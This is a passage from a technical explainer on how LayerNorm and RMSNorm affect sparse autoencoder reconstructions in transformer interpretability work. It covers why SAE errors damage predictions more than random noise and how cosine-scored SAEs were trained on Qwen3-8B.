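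This also happens with RMSNorm because, like LayerNorm, it divides by a quantity that depends partly on the activation's components in directions the unembedding ignores. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, as well as in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

### When a smaller divisor hides a missing component

The divisor usually also falls when a reconstruction omits something that does affect the logits, which hides part of the loss. In the earlier example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15. If the old divisor were 3.4% larger than the new one, removing that head would leave the logit unchanged, and if the difference were any larger, removing it would raise the logit.

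Rushing and Nanda saw this happen in Pythia-160M. When they zeroed the output of an attention head in the last layer, the correct logit rose on some tokens, even though the head had been contributing to it. Pythia runs the attention layer and the MLP of each block in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer, and it must have caused the rise.

How well this compensation works varies from token to token, so the earlier estimate of 30% is rough. Rushing and Nanda divided the normalisation's contribution by the head's original contribution on each token, limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged. The estimate is therefore a share of the head's effect, although they also describe it as a share of the total compensation.

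A higher logit for the correct token also doesn't guarantee a better prediction, because the smaller divisor enlarges every other logit too. This tends to raise the probability of whichever token was already the most likely, whether or not it is correct. An SAE's missing features can therefore do less harm to the loss on easy tokens and more on hard ones.

To limit these side effects, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding replacement with zeros, or holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value during the experiment. Fixing the divisor has a drawback for testing SAEs, because a reconstruction that is 10% too short then gives the sublayer an input that is 10% too short, an error the model would normally remove. Comparing the damage with fixed and recalculated divisors would show how much the normalisation layers change it, but only the test with recalculated divisors measures the original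 model's response.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made this change permanent. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they converted one normalisation at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. The procedure worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, the loss was only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in copies that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

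Researchers often estimate a head's effect on the logits by assuming that LayerNorm's divisor stays the same when the head is removed. In the original GPT-2 small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average true effect. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was exactly zero. The 49% probably overstates the problem for SAEs, because the test removes a head's entire output, while a usable reconstruction keeps most of the residual stream.

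Removing LayerNorm also disabled the entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest ones in GPT-2 medium with their averages, which raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The disabled neurons may explain part of this increase in confidence, but Baroni and colleagues think it is too large to have only that cause.

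Removing LayerNorm also changed activation lengths. In ordinary GPT-2 medium, the length of the residual stream at the first token grows from about 500 to 3,600 at an early attention layer, while other tokens stay far shorter. Without LayerNorm, the first token's length stays between about 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues added a training term that encourages equal lengths, but they saw the same change in experiments without it. Normalisation allows tokens to have very different lengths with little harm to the model, and in GPT-2 those differences shrink once the sublayers have to process the lengths directly.

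Their interpretability experiments did not include spliced SAEs, which would be a useful next step. In a model without LayerNorm, a stream that is 10% too short gives every later sublayer a wrong input, and before the unembedding it shrinks the stream's contribution to the logits by 10%. An error in length alone should therefore do much more damage than in ordinary GPT-2. Splicing SAEs into such a model could also show whether the KL gap depends on normalisation. If SAE reconstructions still did several times as much damage as random errors of the same size, the gap would need another explanation. The experiment would need newly trained SAEs for both the converted model and its fine-tuned counterpart, because fine-tuning changes the activations.

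One result suggests that removing LayerNorm would leave much of the model's nonlinear response in place. Attribution patching uses only the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and it works poorly on the residual stream. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm, whose derivative is zero for changes that only lengthen or shorten the activation vector. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to name the right person, and the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. The remaining error likely comes from the attention layers and MLPs.

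### Does LayerNorm let length through where RMSNorm does not?

Naihin and Stambler found a difference between models with the two kinds of normalisation. For each feature of a trained SAE, they removed the stream's component along the feature's direction and measured the KL divergence on many tokens. They then checked whether the KL divergence correlated better with the cosine similarity between the stream and the feature's direction, which ignores the stream's length, or with the inner product, which is the cosine multiplied by that length.

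| Model | Normalisation | Features for which cosine was the better predictor, from shallow to deep layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 44%, 65%, 78% |
| Pythia-2.8B | LayerNorm | 100% to 40% |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 83–90% to 50–70% |
| Falcon-7B | LayerNorm | 90–100% to 40–47% |

In these LayerNorm models, SAEs that score features by cosine also lost their advantage in deep layers. LayerNorm cancels a uniform change of length just as RMSNorm does, so Naihin and Stambler's suggestion that the stream's mean carries its length into the sublayer can't explain the loss.

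LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean could also explain the result. Suppose two tokens have centred streams of length 6, but the first also has a component of length 8 along the vector of ones, while the second has none. Their full lengths are then 10 and 6. If both contain 3 units of the same feature, orthogonal to the vector of ones, LayerNorm gives the sublayer equal amounts of that feature. The inner product is 3 for both tokens, but the cosine is 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The inner product predicts better here because the cosine divides by the full length, which includes the mean that LayerNorm removes. This would matter only if the mean varies a lot between tokens in deep layers, and the win rates don't show whether it does.

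A win rate near 50% may also reflect how little the lengths vary. When every token has the same length, the two scores are proportional and correlate equally well with any effect. On Qwen3-8B, Naihin and Stambler found that grouping tokens by length lowered cosine's win rate from 80–87% to 40–70% within the groups. Much of cosine's apparent advantage came from differences in length between groups. If lengths vary less in the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon, cosine's advantage would shrink there too. Its win rate wouldn't obviously fall below 50%, so this can't fully explain the lowest values.

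The models also differ in block design. Pythia and Falcon-7B run attention and MLP layers in parallel, whereas Qwen3-8B runs them in sequence, so comparing these four models can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of block design. Vardhan and Teja even found the opposite pattern, with the one RMSNorm model they tested being more sensitive to length than their LayerNorm models. Repeating the comparison only among tokens of similar length, with the mean already subtracted from the activations and feature directions, would test both alternative explanations.

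## Why SAE errors in direction cost more than random ones

In Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small, SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors at the same distance from the activation and the same angle to it. At a typical error size, the geometry of one normalisation layer accounts for an increase of only about 9%. The rest must depend on the direction of the reconstruction error. Researchers have suggested that the random baseline is too mild, that SAEs leave out whole features, that errors along feature directions cross thresholds, and that part of the error is of a different kind. These explanations overlap, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The worked examples in this section are calculations, not measurements.

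### Isotropic noise mostly misses what the model reads

Isotropic noise is equally likely to point in any direction, but a model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. The later layers were trained on these activations, so little in their training would have made them sensitive to directions along which activations barely vary. Most of an isotropic error lies in such directions. An SAE's error probably doesn't, because the activation and its reconstruction both stay close to the directions along which activations vary a lot.

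For small errors, the damage is roughly a quadratic function of the error, $e^{\top}Ae$, where the matrix $A$ describes how sensitive the rest of the model is to each direction. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. For errors of length $\varepsilon$, the average damage is

$$\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}A}{d}\ \text{ for isotropic noise,}\qquad \varepsilon^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(AC)}{\operatorname{tr}C}\ \text{ for noise that follows the covariance.}$$

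The second is larger if the model is more sensitive to the directions in which activations vary more. In the extreme case, the later layers respond equally to $k$ directions and ignore the others, and the SAE's error lies entirely within those $k$. The error then does $d/k$ times as much damage as isotropic noise. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a ratio of 2.2 would require about 349 such directions, and a ratio of 4.5 about 171. Those numbers are not implausible, so the mild baseline could in principle explain the whole gap.

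Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic noise. They followed Gurnee's set-up in GPT-2 small and again measured the KL divergence, but made most of their changes just before layer 6.

Their covariance-matched baseline takes the direction of the error from the difference between two random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. A second baseline uses the difference between two real activations from other tokens. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths.

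Earlier experiments had moved each activation directly towards another one, which partly subtracts the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction increases the damage on average. A baseline that included it would have been too damaging for a fair comparison with SAE errors, which don't necessarily subtract the original.

They reproduced Gurnee's gap with isotropic noise. With either realistic baseline, the average KL divergence was generally closer to that of the SAE's reconstruction. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal across SAEs with quite different numbers of active features. The match varied considerably between layers. Lee, posting as Daniel (2024), lists the baseline, the SAEs and peculiarities of individual layers as possible reasons.

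The two realistic baselines did almost the same damage at layer 6. Real activations probably form clusters that a normal distribution with the same covariance doesn't reproduce, but the clusters seem to have mattered little.

End-to-end SAEs, whose training penalises changes to the model's output as well as distance from the activation, provide more evidence that the model tolerates errors in some directions. Lee and Heimersheim scaled each SAE's error to lengths of up to 101. For comparison, two real activations are about 82 apart on average. For ordinary SAEs, the damage rose much as it did for covariance-matched noise. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Daniel suspects that these SAEs exploit space outside the region that activations normally occupy.

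Lee and Heimersheim conclude that SAE errors are no longer pathologically large, but only the comparison has changed. A spliced reconstruction still alters the predictions and raises the loss as much as before, but covariance-matched noise of the same length does similar harm. This more realistic noise is harmful because it adds and removes random amounts of what the model represents. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) say that the gap disappeared under the new baseline, which is too strong given the differences between layers.

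Normalisation removes errors in an activation's length. On average, 1/768 of an isotropic error's squared length lies along the activation. The share is probably somewhat larger for covariance-matched noise, because activations tend to lie along the directions in which they vary. Normalisation should therefore remove slightly more of the covariance-matched noise, which doesn't support this explanation, because the explanation requires such noise to do more damage than isotropic noise.

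The gains could matter more, because a normalisation layer with small gains on some coordinates shrinks any noise there before it reaches the sublayer. Part of the model's tolerance for isotropic noise may therefore come from the normalisation layers. Lee and Heimersheim didn't separate the effect of the gains from that of the weights that follow.

### Features missing from the reconstruction

The baseline may explain why SAE errors look bad next to isotropic noise, but it doesn't identify what the SAE gets wrong. The SAE may leave out some features altogether. Gurnee suspected that the missing features are dense ones, meaning those active on a large share of tokens. An L1 penalty adds to the loss on every token where a feature is active, so the SAE might drop some dense features. He also suggested that a noisy version of every feature might harm the predictions less than an accurate version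 of only some.

Being penalised on many tokens doesn't by itself cause an SAE to drop a dense feature, because keeping the feature also reduces the squared error on all those tokens. In the one-feature derivation, the penalty eliminates any feature with strength below $\lambda/2$, whether common or rare, so the dense features at risk are the weak ones. If $\lambda = 2$ and the SAE drops fifty orthogonal features of strength 0.9, the reconstruction loses a component of length 6.4 on every token where all fifty are active. A TopK SAE can lose the same features because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token.

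SAEs without an L1 penalty learn many dense features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, counted a feature as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They took activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense features. A new SAE trained on the remainder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features, the SAE trained on the remainder learned dense features again. The dense signals are therefore present in the model's activations and aren't an artefact of SAE training.

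Most of the dense features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Because a feature's strength can't be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a signal that varies both ways along a line. When an SAE can use only a limited number of features per token, a signal that is always present also takes up one of them on every token.

Some of these features act through normalisation. Sun and colleagues found features aligned with directions that the unembedding nearly cancels. Three-quarters of these features were dense, and those made up 40% of that SAE's dense features. Removing some of them from the residual stream changed the entropy of the predictions much more than removing randomly chosen features. For the feature with the largest effect, the change shrank substantially when they held the RMSNorm divisor fixed. If an SAE leaves out such a feature, the final normalisation causes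 much of the resulting damage.

Normalisation also makes omitting a feature worse than doubling it. Suppose an activation of length 10 contains a feature of strength 3, orthogonal to the rest of the activation.

| Error in the feature | Distance from the original | Length of the result | Turn | $E^2/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 9.54 | 17.5° | 0.092 |
| Doubled | 3 | 11.3 | 14.7° | 0.066 |

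The squared error after normalisation is 40% larger for the omission, because an error of the same size changes the direction of a shorter vector more. Lee and Heimersheim cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which removing a feature affected the model much more than doubling it. The geometry explains some of this asymmetry, but probably not all of it.

Omitting features can explain the gap only with a further assumption about how the model responds. The model might be especially sensitive to feature directions as a group, so that missing features do more damage than isotropic noise, but this is the mild-baseline explanation again. Alternatively, one large error might do more damage than several small ones with the same total squared size, even in equally important features. That requires a non-quadratic response, because if damage is quadratic and the model is equally sensitive to every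 feature, an error of 1 in a single feature does as much damage as errors of 0.5 in each of four features.

### Errors that cross a threshold

A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested such a response. A model's feature directions overlap, so a later layer that reads one feature by taking a dot product with the activation also picks up a little of many others. To compute reliably, the model has to correct for this interference, for instance by treating readings below a threshold as zero.

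Random noise would then be mostly harmless, because in a high-dimensional space it is nearly orthogonal to every direction the model reads. In 768 dimensions, an isotropic error of length 3 typically changes a reading by $3/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.11. An error of length 3 along one feature changes that feature's reading by 3. If the threshold is 0.5, only the second error is large enough to affect the model. An error of the same length spread evenly over fifty orthogonal features changes each reading by 0.42, and whether that is enough depends on how close the readings already were to the threshold.

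If the argument is right, errors along feature directions should do much more damage than other errors of the same small length. The commenter proposed testing this by slightly changing the strengths of an SAE's active features, without switching any on or off, and comparing the damage with that of a random error of the same length. On this view, the KL gap would be mild evidence that SAEs work, since their errors would hurt only because they lie along real features. The commenter wasn't very confident, partly because the argument best fits an SAE with perfect feature directions and inaccurate strengths, whereas real SAEs get both somewhat wrong.

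Gurnee replied that the theory seems to predict that reconstructions are always far worse than the random draws, but many of his did about as much damage as a typical draw. This is evidence against every SAE error crossing a threshold. If many errors are close to the threshold, as in the fifty-feature example, the reconstruction would be harmless on some tokens and very damaging on others, which is closer to what he found.

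#### Activation plateaus

Experiments show that small errors have little effect on a model's output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved gradually from one activation to another after the first layer and tracked the model's output. The output barely changed within regions and then changed sharply at their boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. Moving between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way.

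Researchers call the flat part of such a curve an activation plateau. *Activation plateaus*, a later study of where these plateaus emerge, notes that they raise questions about how models represent continuous quantities.

The choice of measure can exaggerate a plateau. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that KL divergence produced a similar step even when they changed the activation just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct errors. They therefore measured how far the final layer's activation moved. On this measure, the early part of the curve rises linearly, and Daniel reports the same for small errors. The model seems to dampen small errors, whereas a hard threshold would remove them.

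#### Synthetic activations made of SAE features

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether SAE features behave like the model's own. For each of 1,000 ten-token prompts, they took the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 small and moved it towards various targets in steps of 0.5. Activations there typically have a length of about 56. For each target, they recorded where the final layer's response was steepest.

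| Target | Distance at the steepest response |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| SAE features chosen by frequency and mutual angles | 21.7 |
| SAE features chosen by frequency only | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random vector | 26.2 |

GPT-2 reacted sooner to real activations than to random vectors with the same covariance, and a suitable combination of SAE features had nearly the same effect as real activations. This supports the idea that feature directions matter beyond their covariance, but every direction in this test also subtracted the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim avoided the subtraction, the difference between real and covariance-matched directions almost vanished.

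Giglemiani and colleagues also started from the synthetic activations and moved towards random targets. Real activations had clear plateaus around them, but those around the synthetic ones were much weaker. A plausible set of features is therefore not enough to make an activation robust. In further tests, SAE reconstruction error appeared to contribute little to the difference.

Adding a single feature also gives mixed results. Lee and Heimersheim added SAE features that were inactive in the passage and found that they did more damage on average than isotropic noise. They did more damage than covariance-matched noise in some cases and less in others, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity. Features from sparser SAEs had larger effects. If thresholds dominated, a single genuine feature should reliably do more damage than a mixture of many. But the SAE features may match the real ones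 imperfectly, and Daniel notes that those from sparser SAEs may simply align better with the directions in which activations vary most.

#### Pure directions and mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the difference between single features and mixtures more directly. They rotated each of 30 activations from layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model crossed a set level, then repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

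Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles for the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ the angle for a mixture with weights $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

An exponent of 2 gives a quadratic response, like the one in the formula for the mild baseline. With a higher exponent, a mixture has to be larger than a quadratic response would require. As $p$ approaches infinity, each direction gets its own independent threshold. A quadratic response has at most $d$ independent sensitivities, so it can't single out every feature in a model with more features than dimensions.

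| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Frequently active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Averaged differences between random real activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components of the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
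| Isotropic random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for matched prompts held in five other models. Averaged differences between real activations inherit the activations' covariance but had an exponent close to 2, so covariance alone doesn't produce the effect. This doesn't contradict Lee and Heimersheim, because the fit divides out the model's sensitivity to each pure direction, so the model can be very sensitive to a direction that still has an exponent of 2.

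The effect on damage is fairly small at these exponents. For two equally sensitive directions and $p = 2.28$, an even mixture has to be only about 4% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The difference grows with the number of directions. Suppose the fit extends to 768 orthogonal, equally sensitive features, and the damage from any one of them grows with the square of the error. An error spread evenly over fifty features then does

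$$\left(\frac{768}{50}\right)^{1-2/p}$$

times as much damage as an error of the same length spread evenly over all 768. This gives a factor of 1.4 for $p = 2.28$ and 2.5 for $p = 3$. At the exponents measured so far, thresholds could supply part of the KL gap but would need help to reach a factor of two.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponents are probably higher, because the directions they used only approximate the model's features. In an artificial network with known features, they found exponents of 3 to 3.4 for the true features, and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. But that network differs greatly from a language model, and they don't rely much on the exact values.

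They also consider another possible explanation for the plateaus, that normal activations may lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the model moves small deviations back towards it. This wouldn't require a separate correction for each feature. In preliminary work, they found that directions with high exponents don't always behave like features. They tested feature directions rather than reconstruction errors, so the size of the effect on a real SAE's error remains unknown.

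Every rotation kept the length fixed, so normalisation can't explain the difference in exponents by removing length errors. It can affect which errors cross a threshold, because the same raw error changes the readings more when the activation is short. When an activation of length 10 loses a component of length 3, dividing by the smaller length also increases every remaining reading by 4.8%, which could push a few over their thresholds.

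### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues took a different approach and looked for distinct parts within the error itself. They used SAEs without an L1 penalty: Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 and a similar collection of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation:

$$x-\hat{x}=Bx+n(x).$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder $n(x)$ the nonlinear error. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, $Bx$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error. Much of an SAE's error therefore falls in directions that the SAE consistently reconstructs badly, so the error is far from random.

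The matrix captures much more than shrinkage. If an SAE only shortened every activation by the same proportion, the error would be a fixed multiple of $x$. A matrix could then predict it perfectly, and the linear error would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation. Engels and colleagues found about 0.5. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, which ordinary error alone would explain if the squared error were 19% of the activations' mean squared length.

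A cosine of 0.5 puts about a quarter of the linear error's squared length along the activation, where it shortens the vector. Normalisation undoes the change in length, but here too the shortening increases the turn. For example, if an activation has length 10 and an error of length 3 points backwards at 60 degrees to the activation's line, the vector turns by 17.0 degrees. This is slightly more than the 16.7 degrees for an error of length 3 at right angles to the activation. Normalisation therefore gives the linear error no advantage over random noise.

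Engels and colleagues interpret the two parts by assuming that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component that a sparse dictionary can't represent. The SAE's error then has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, the dense component, and mistakes in the features the dictionary contains. They suggest that the linear error comes mainly from the first two, and the nonlinear error mainly from the third.

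The estimates of the dense component and of the SAE's own mistakes were tested by using SAE outputs, whose features were known, as artificial activations and adding controlled amounts of noise. The estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the artificial activations, and the estimate of the SAE's own mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the SAE's reconstruction of them. The separation wasn't perfect, so some of the dense component may end up in the nonlinear error.

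In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features. This supports the explanation based on missing features, since a larger dictionary can learn some of the features a smaller one lacks. But large SAEs still did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The features learned from the linear error were somewhat easier to interpret. A better way of choosing the active features and their strengths reduced the original SAE's total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

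Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, then spliced the result into the model. Each recovered a share of the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear error possibly contributing slightly more. So the two kinds of error seem to differ in origin but to be about equally harmful per unit of error. The distinction helps predict what a larger dictionary can repair, but it doesn't explain the KL gap.

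### Does the gap persist without an L1 penalty?

Gurnee used SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, and Lee and Heimersheim used the same ones for their comparison across layers. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs trained without that penalty but didn't compare them with random substitutions at equal distance. None of these experiments shows whether the gap between SAE errors and random ones persists in TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

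The gap between the damage done by SAE errors and by random errors of the same size is probably smaller for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE did less damage than a ReLU SAE with the same squared error. Isotropic noise of matching length should do about the same damage in both cases, so the ratio of SAE damage to random damage should have been lower for the TopK SAE. The comparison doesn't show how close that ratio came to 1.

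Some gap between TopK SAE errors and isotropic noise is likely to remain, because removing the L1 penalty doesn't make the model equally sensitive to all directions, and a TopK dictionary still leaves features out. The comparison with covariance-matched noise is harder to predict. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, SAEs already did about as much damage as that noise, so a TopK SAE that does less damage at the same distance might do less than the noise does.

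## Training autoencoders for what the normalised model reads

Removing the L1 penalty stops an SAE from shrinking its features, but the loss still measures squared error in the unnormalised stream. It penalises length errors that normalisation removes before the next sublayer, and it gives an error of length 3 the same weight whether the activation is short or long. Training can take normalisation into account in four places: the input to the SAE, the score that decides which features are active, the length of the output, and the loss.

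### One scale for all activations, or one for each

The mildest change divides every activation in the dataset by the same constant $s$ and multiplies the reconstructions by $s$ afterwards. This keeps the differences in length between tokens. For a TopK SAE it multiplies the whole loss by $1/s^2$ and leaves the minimum where it was. With an L1 penalty, the loss in the original units becomes

$$\frac{1}{s^2}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda s\,\|f(x)\|_1\Big),$$

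so a penalty of $\lambda$ on the scaled activations acts like $\lambda s$ on the originals. This helps when training SAEs on several layers. Activations in Qwen3-8B are about seven times longer at layer 27 than at layer 9, so without scaling, the same $\lambda$ would shrink features about seven times less there, relative to the activation's length.

Scaling all activations by a single constant doesn't change how much each token counts in the loss relative to the others. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* shows that in GPT-2 small, layer 6 activations at the first position of a passage have a length of around 3,000. An error of 1% on such an activation adds as much to the loss as an error of 30% on an activation of length 100.

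Dividing each activation $x$ by its own length changes the loss on an error $e$ to $\|e\|^2/\|x\|^2$, so each token's loss depends on its relative error. Relative error is much closer than absolute error to what a normalisation layer passes on. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations normalised like this.

The SAE no longer receives the activation's length, so the experimenter has to store that length and multiply the SAE's output by it before splicing. Without this step, an activation of length 100 would return to the stream with a length of about 1, and the next few additions to the stream would determine the direction of the total. The stored length is one number per token that bypasses the sparse code, so no feature accounts for it.

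### Scoring features by cosine

An ordinary encoder scores a feature by the inner product of its encoder direction $w_i$ with the activation, which equals $\|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w_i)$. Doubling the activation's length doubles every score, although the next sublayer receives the same normalised input. Naihin and Stambler argue that this dependence on length wastes much of the dictionary. They use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, up to a shared budget such as an average of 80 active features per token. A feature can therefore be kept because its activation is long, while a feature that better matches a shorter activation is dropped.

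Their cosine-scored SAE replaces only the score:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from the activation, giving $x_c = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$.
2. Compute the cosine between $x_c$ and each encoder direction, which always has length one.
3. Multiply by a learned scale that may depend on the length of $x_c$, and add the feature's bias:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i)+b_{\mathrm{enc},i}.$$

4. Apply ReLU and BatchTopK, then decode as usual and minimise the ordinary squared error.

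With $a=1$ the score is an inner product up to a constant, and with $a=0$ it ignores length. Training starts at $a=0$ and can move to any value. Suppose a batch has room for only one of two candidate features, and ignore $b$ and the biases:

| Candidate | Length of $x_c$ | Cosine | Score at $a=1$ | Score at $a=0.258$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good match, short activation | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 1.09 |
| Poor match, long activation | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.55 |

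The inner product selects the poor match. Naihin and Stambler's SAE learned the exponent 0.258 at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. With that exponent, doubling an activation's length raises the scores by only about 20% before the bias is added. At layer 9 the exponent was 0.025, so the score there was almost a pure cosine.

In a second version, each feature's exponent combines a shared base with an individual offset. At layer 18 these exponents averaged 0.076, and none exceeded 0.5. The shared base was necessary. When Naihin and Stambler let the exponents vary freely at layer 27, features with slightly larger exponents were selected more often on long activations, which raised the threshold for all the others. About 43,000 of the 65,536 features stopped activating within 500 training steps.

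#### Why a pure cosine fails

Dropping the scale and using the cosine alone worked poorly in a short trial at layer 27. The SAE had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.009, and 97% of its features were dead, meaning that they no longer activated on any token. The decoder has to reproduce activations at full length, which averages 407 at that layer, but a cosine is at most 1. Leaving biases aside, 80 active features can produce a vector of length at most 80, and at most about 9 if their directions are orthogonal. Nearly all of the squared error then comes from the missing length, and the features get almost no useful gradient.

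Adding only the constant scale $e^b$ raised the FVE to 0.449, with 76% of features dead. A constant can match the average length but not the differences in length between tokens. The learned exponent preserves some of those differences.

The starting value of $b$ matters too. Naihin and Stambler normally set the initial scale to $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for these models. In Mistral-7B, whose activations at layer 8 are much shorter, this made the initial scores about ten times too large and killed every feature. Setting the initial scale to the average activation length fixed the problem.

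The cosine score also leaves out the normalisation layer's gains, $g$. Naihin and Stambler suggest using $\cos(g\odot x_c,w_i)$ in future work. A residual-stream SAE feeds many sublayers, each with its own gains, so it isn't obvious which $g$ to choose.

### Restoring the length, or leaving it out of the loss

Another version keeps the pure cosine and repairs the length after decoding. If $r$ is the weighted sum of decoder directions, the output is

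$$\hat{x} = \|x_c\|\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The reconstruction now has the same length as the activation when both are measured from the decoder bias. By the earlier split into length and direction, its squared error is $2\|x_c\|^2(1-\cos t)$, where $t$ is the angle between $r$ and $x_c$. If the bias is zero, this equals the squared post-normalisation error without gains, multiplied by $\|x\|^2/d$. Training therefore penalises only errors in direction, but gives them more weight for longer activations.

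Restoring the length prevented the collapse. In short trials at layer 27, SAEs with restoration had an FVE of about 0.55 and no dead features, while those without it had an FVE of 0.08 to 0.14 and about 89% dead features.

A more direct approach is to compute the squared error after passing both the activation and its reconstruction through the normalisation layer. Naihin and Stambler tried this with the learned exponent, which fell to about −0.4. At that value, doubling an activation's length lowers its scores by about a quarter. They report few other results for this version and don't explain why the exponent became negative. Perhaps it did because this loss counts short and long activations equally, and the short ones needed more features than they would otherwise have received.

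A post-normalisation loss doesn't depend on the reconstruction's length, so nothing keeps that length near the right value, and later blocks would add their outputs to a stream of arbitrary length. Adding an L1 penalty would make this worse. If the decoder bias is zero, halving every feature strength halves the penalty and leaves the normalised error unchanged, so training would keep shortening the reconstruction.

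### What cosine scoring gained on Qwen3-8B

Naihin and Stambler trained each of the SAEs on 500 million tokens and compared them on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Their main test was single-feature probing. For each of eight text-classification datasets, they found the features that best predicted the labels and measured how accurately a simple classifier could classify the texts using only one feature.

| SAE | FVE | Probing accuracy | Dead features |
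|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.770 | 0.667 | 0% |
| Cosine, one exponent | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0% |
| Cosine, exponent per feature | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0% |
| Pure cosine, length restored | 0.767 | 0.783 | 4.3% |

The first three rows average three training runs, and the last is a single run. Splicing fidelity hardly changed. On scales where 1 means that the model's outputs are unaffected, all the SAEs scored 0.984 to 0.985 for KL divergence and 0.991 to 0.993 for cross-entropy. The cosine score produced features that match human categories better, but it didn't make the reconstruction a better substitute for the activation. This isn't surprising, since the cosine SAE still minimises the same squared error.

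Individual features were no easier to interpret in the per-feature cosine SAE. A language model judged 19.2% of them to be interpretable, compared with 20.1% of the ordinary SAE's. Naihin and Stambler conclude that the ordinary SAE fails to learn many content features and that most of its features respond to length. They found 8,661 features that pointed in similar directions in both SAEs and were active on the same tokens. When the probes used only these features, the accuracy gap fell from 14.9 percentage points to 2.0.

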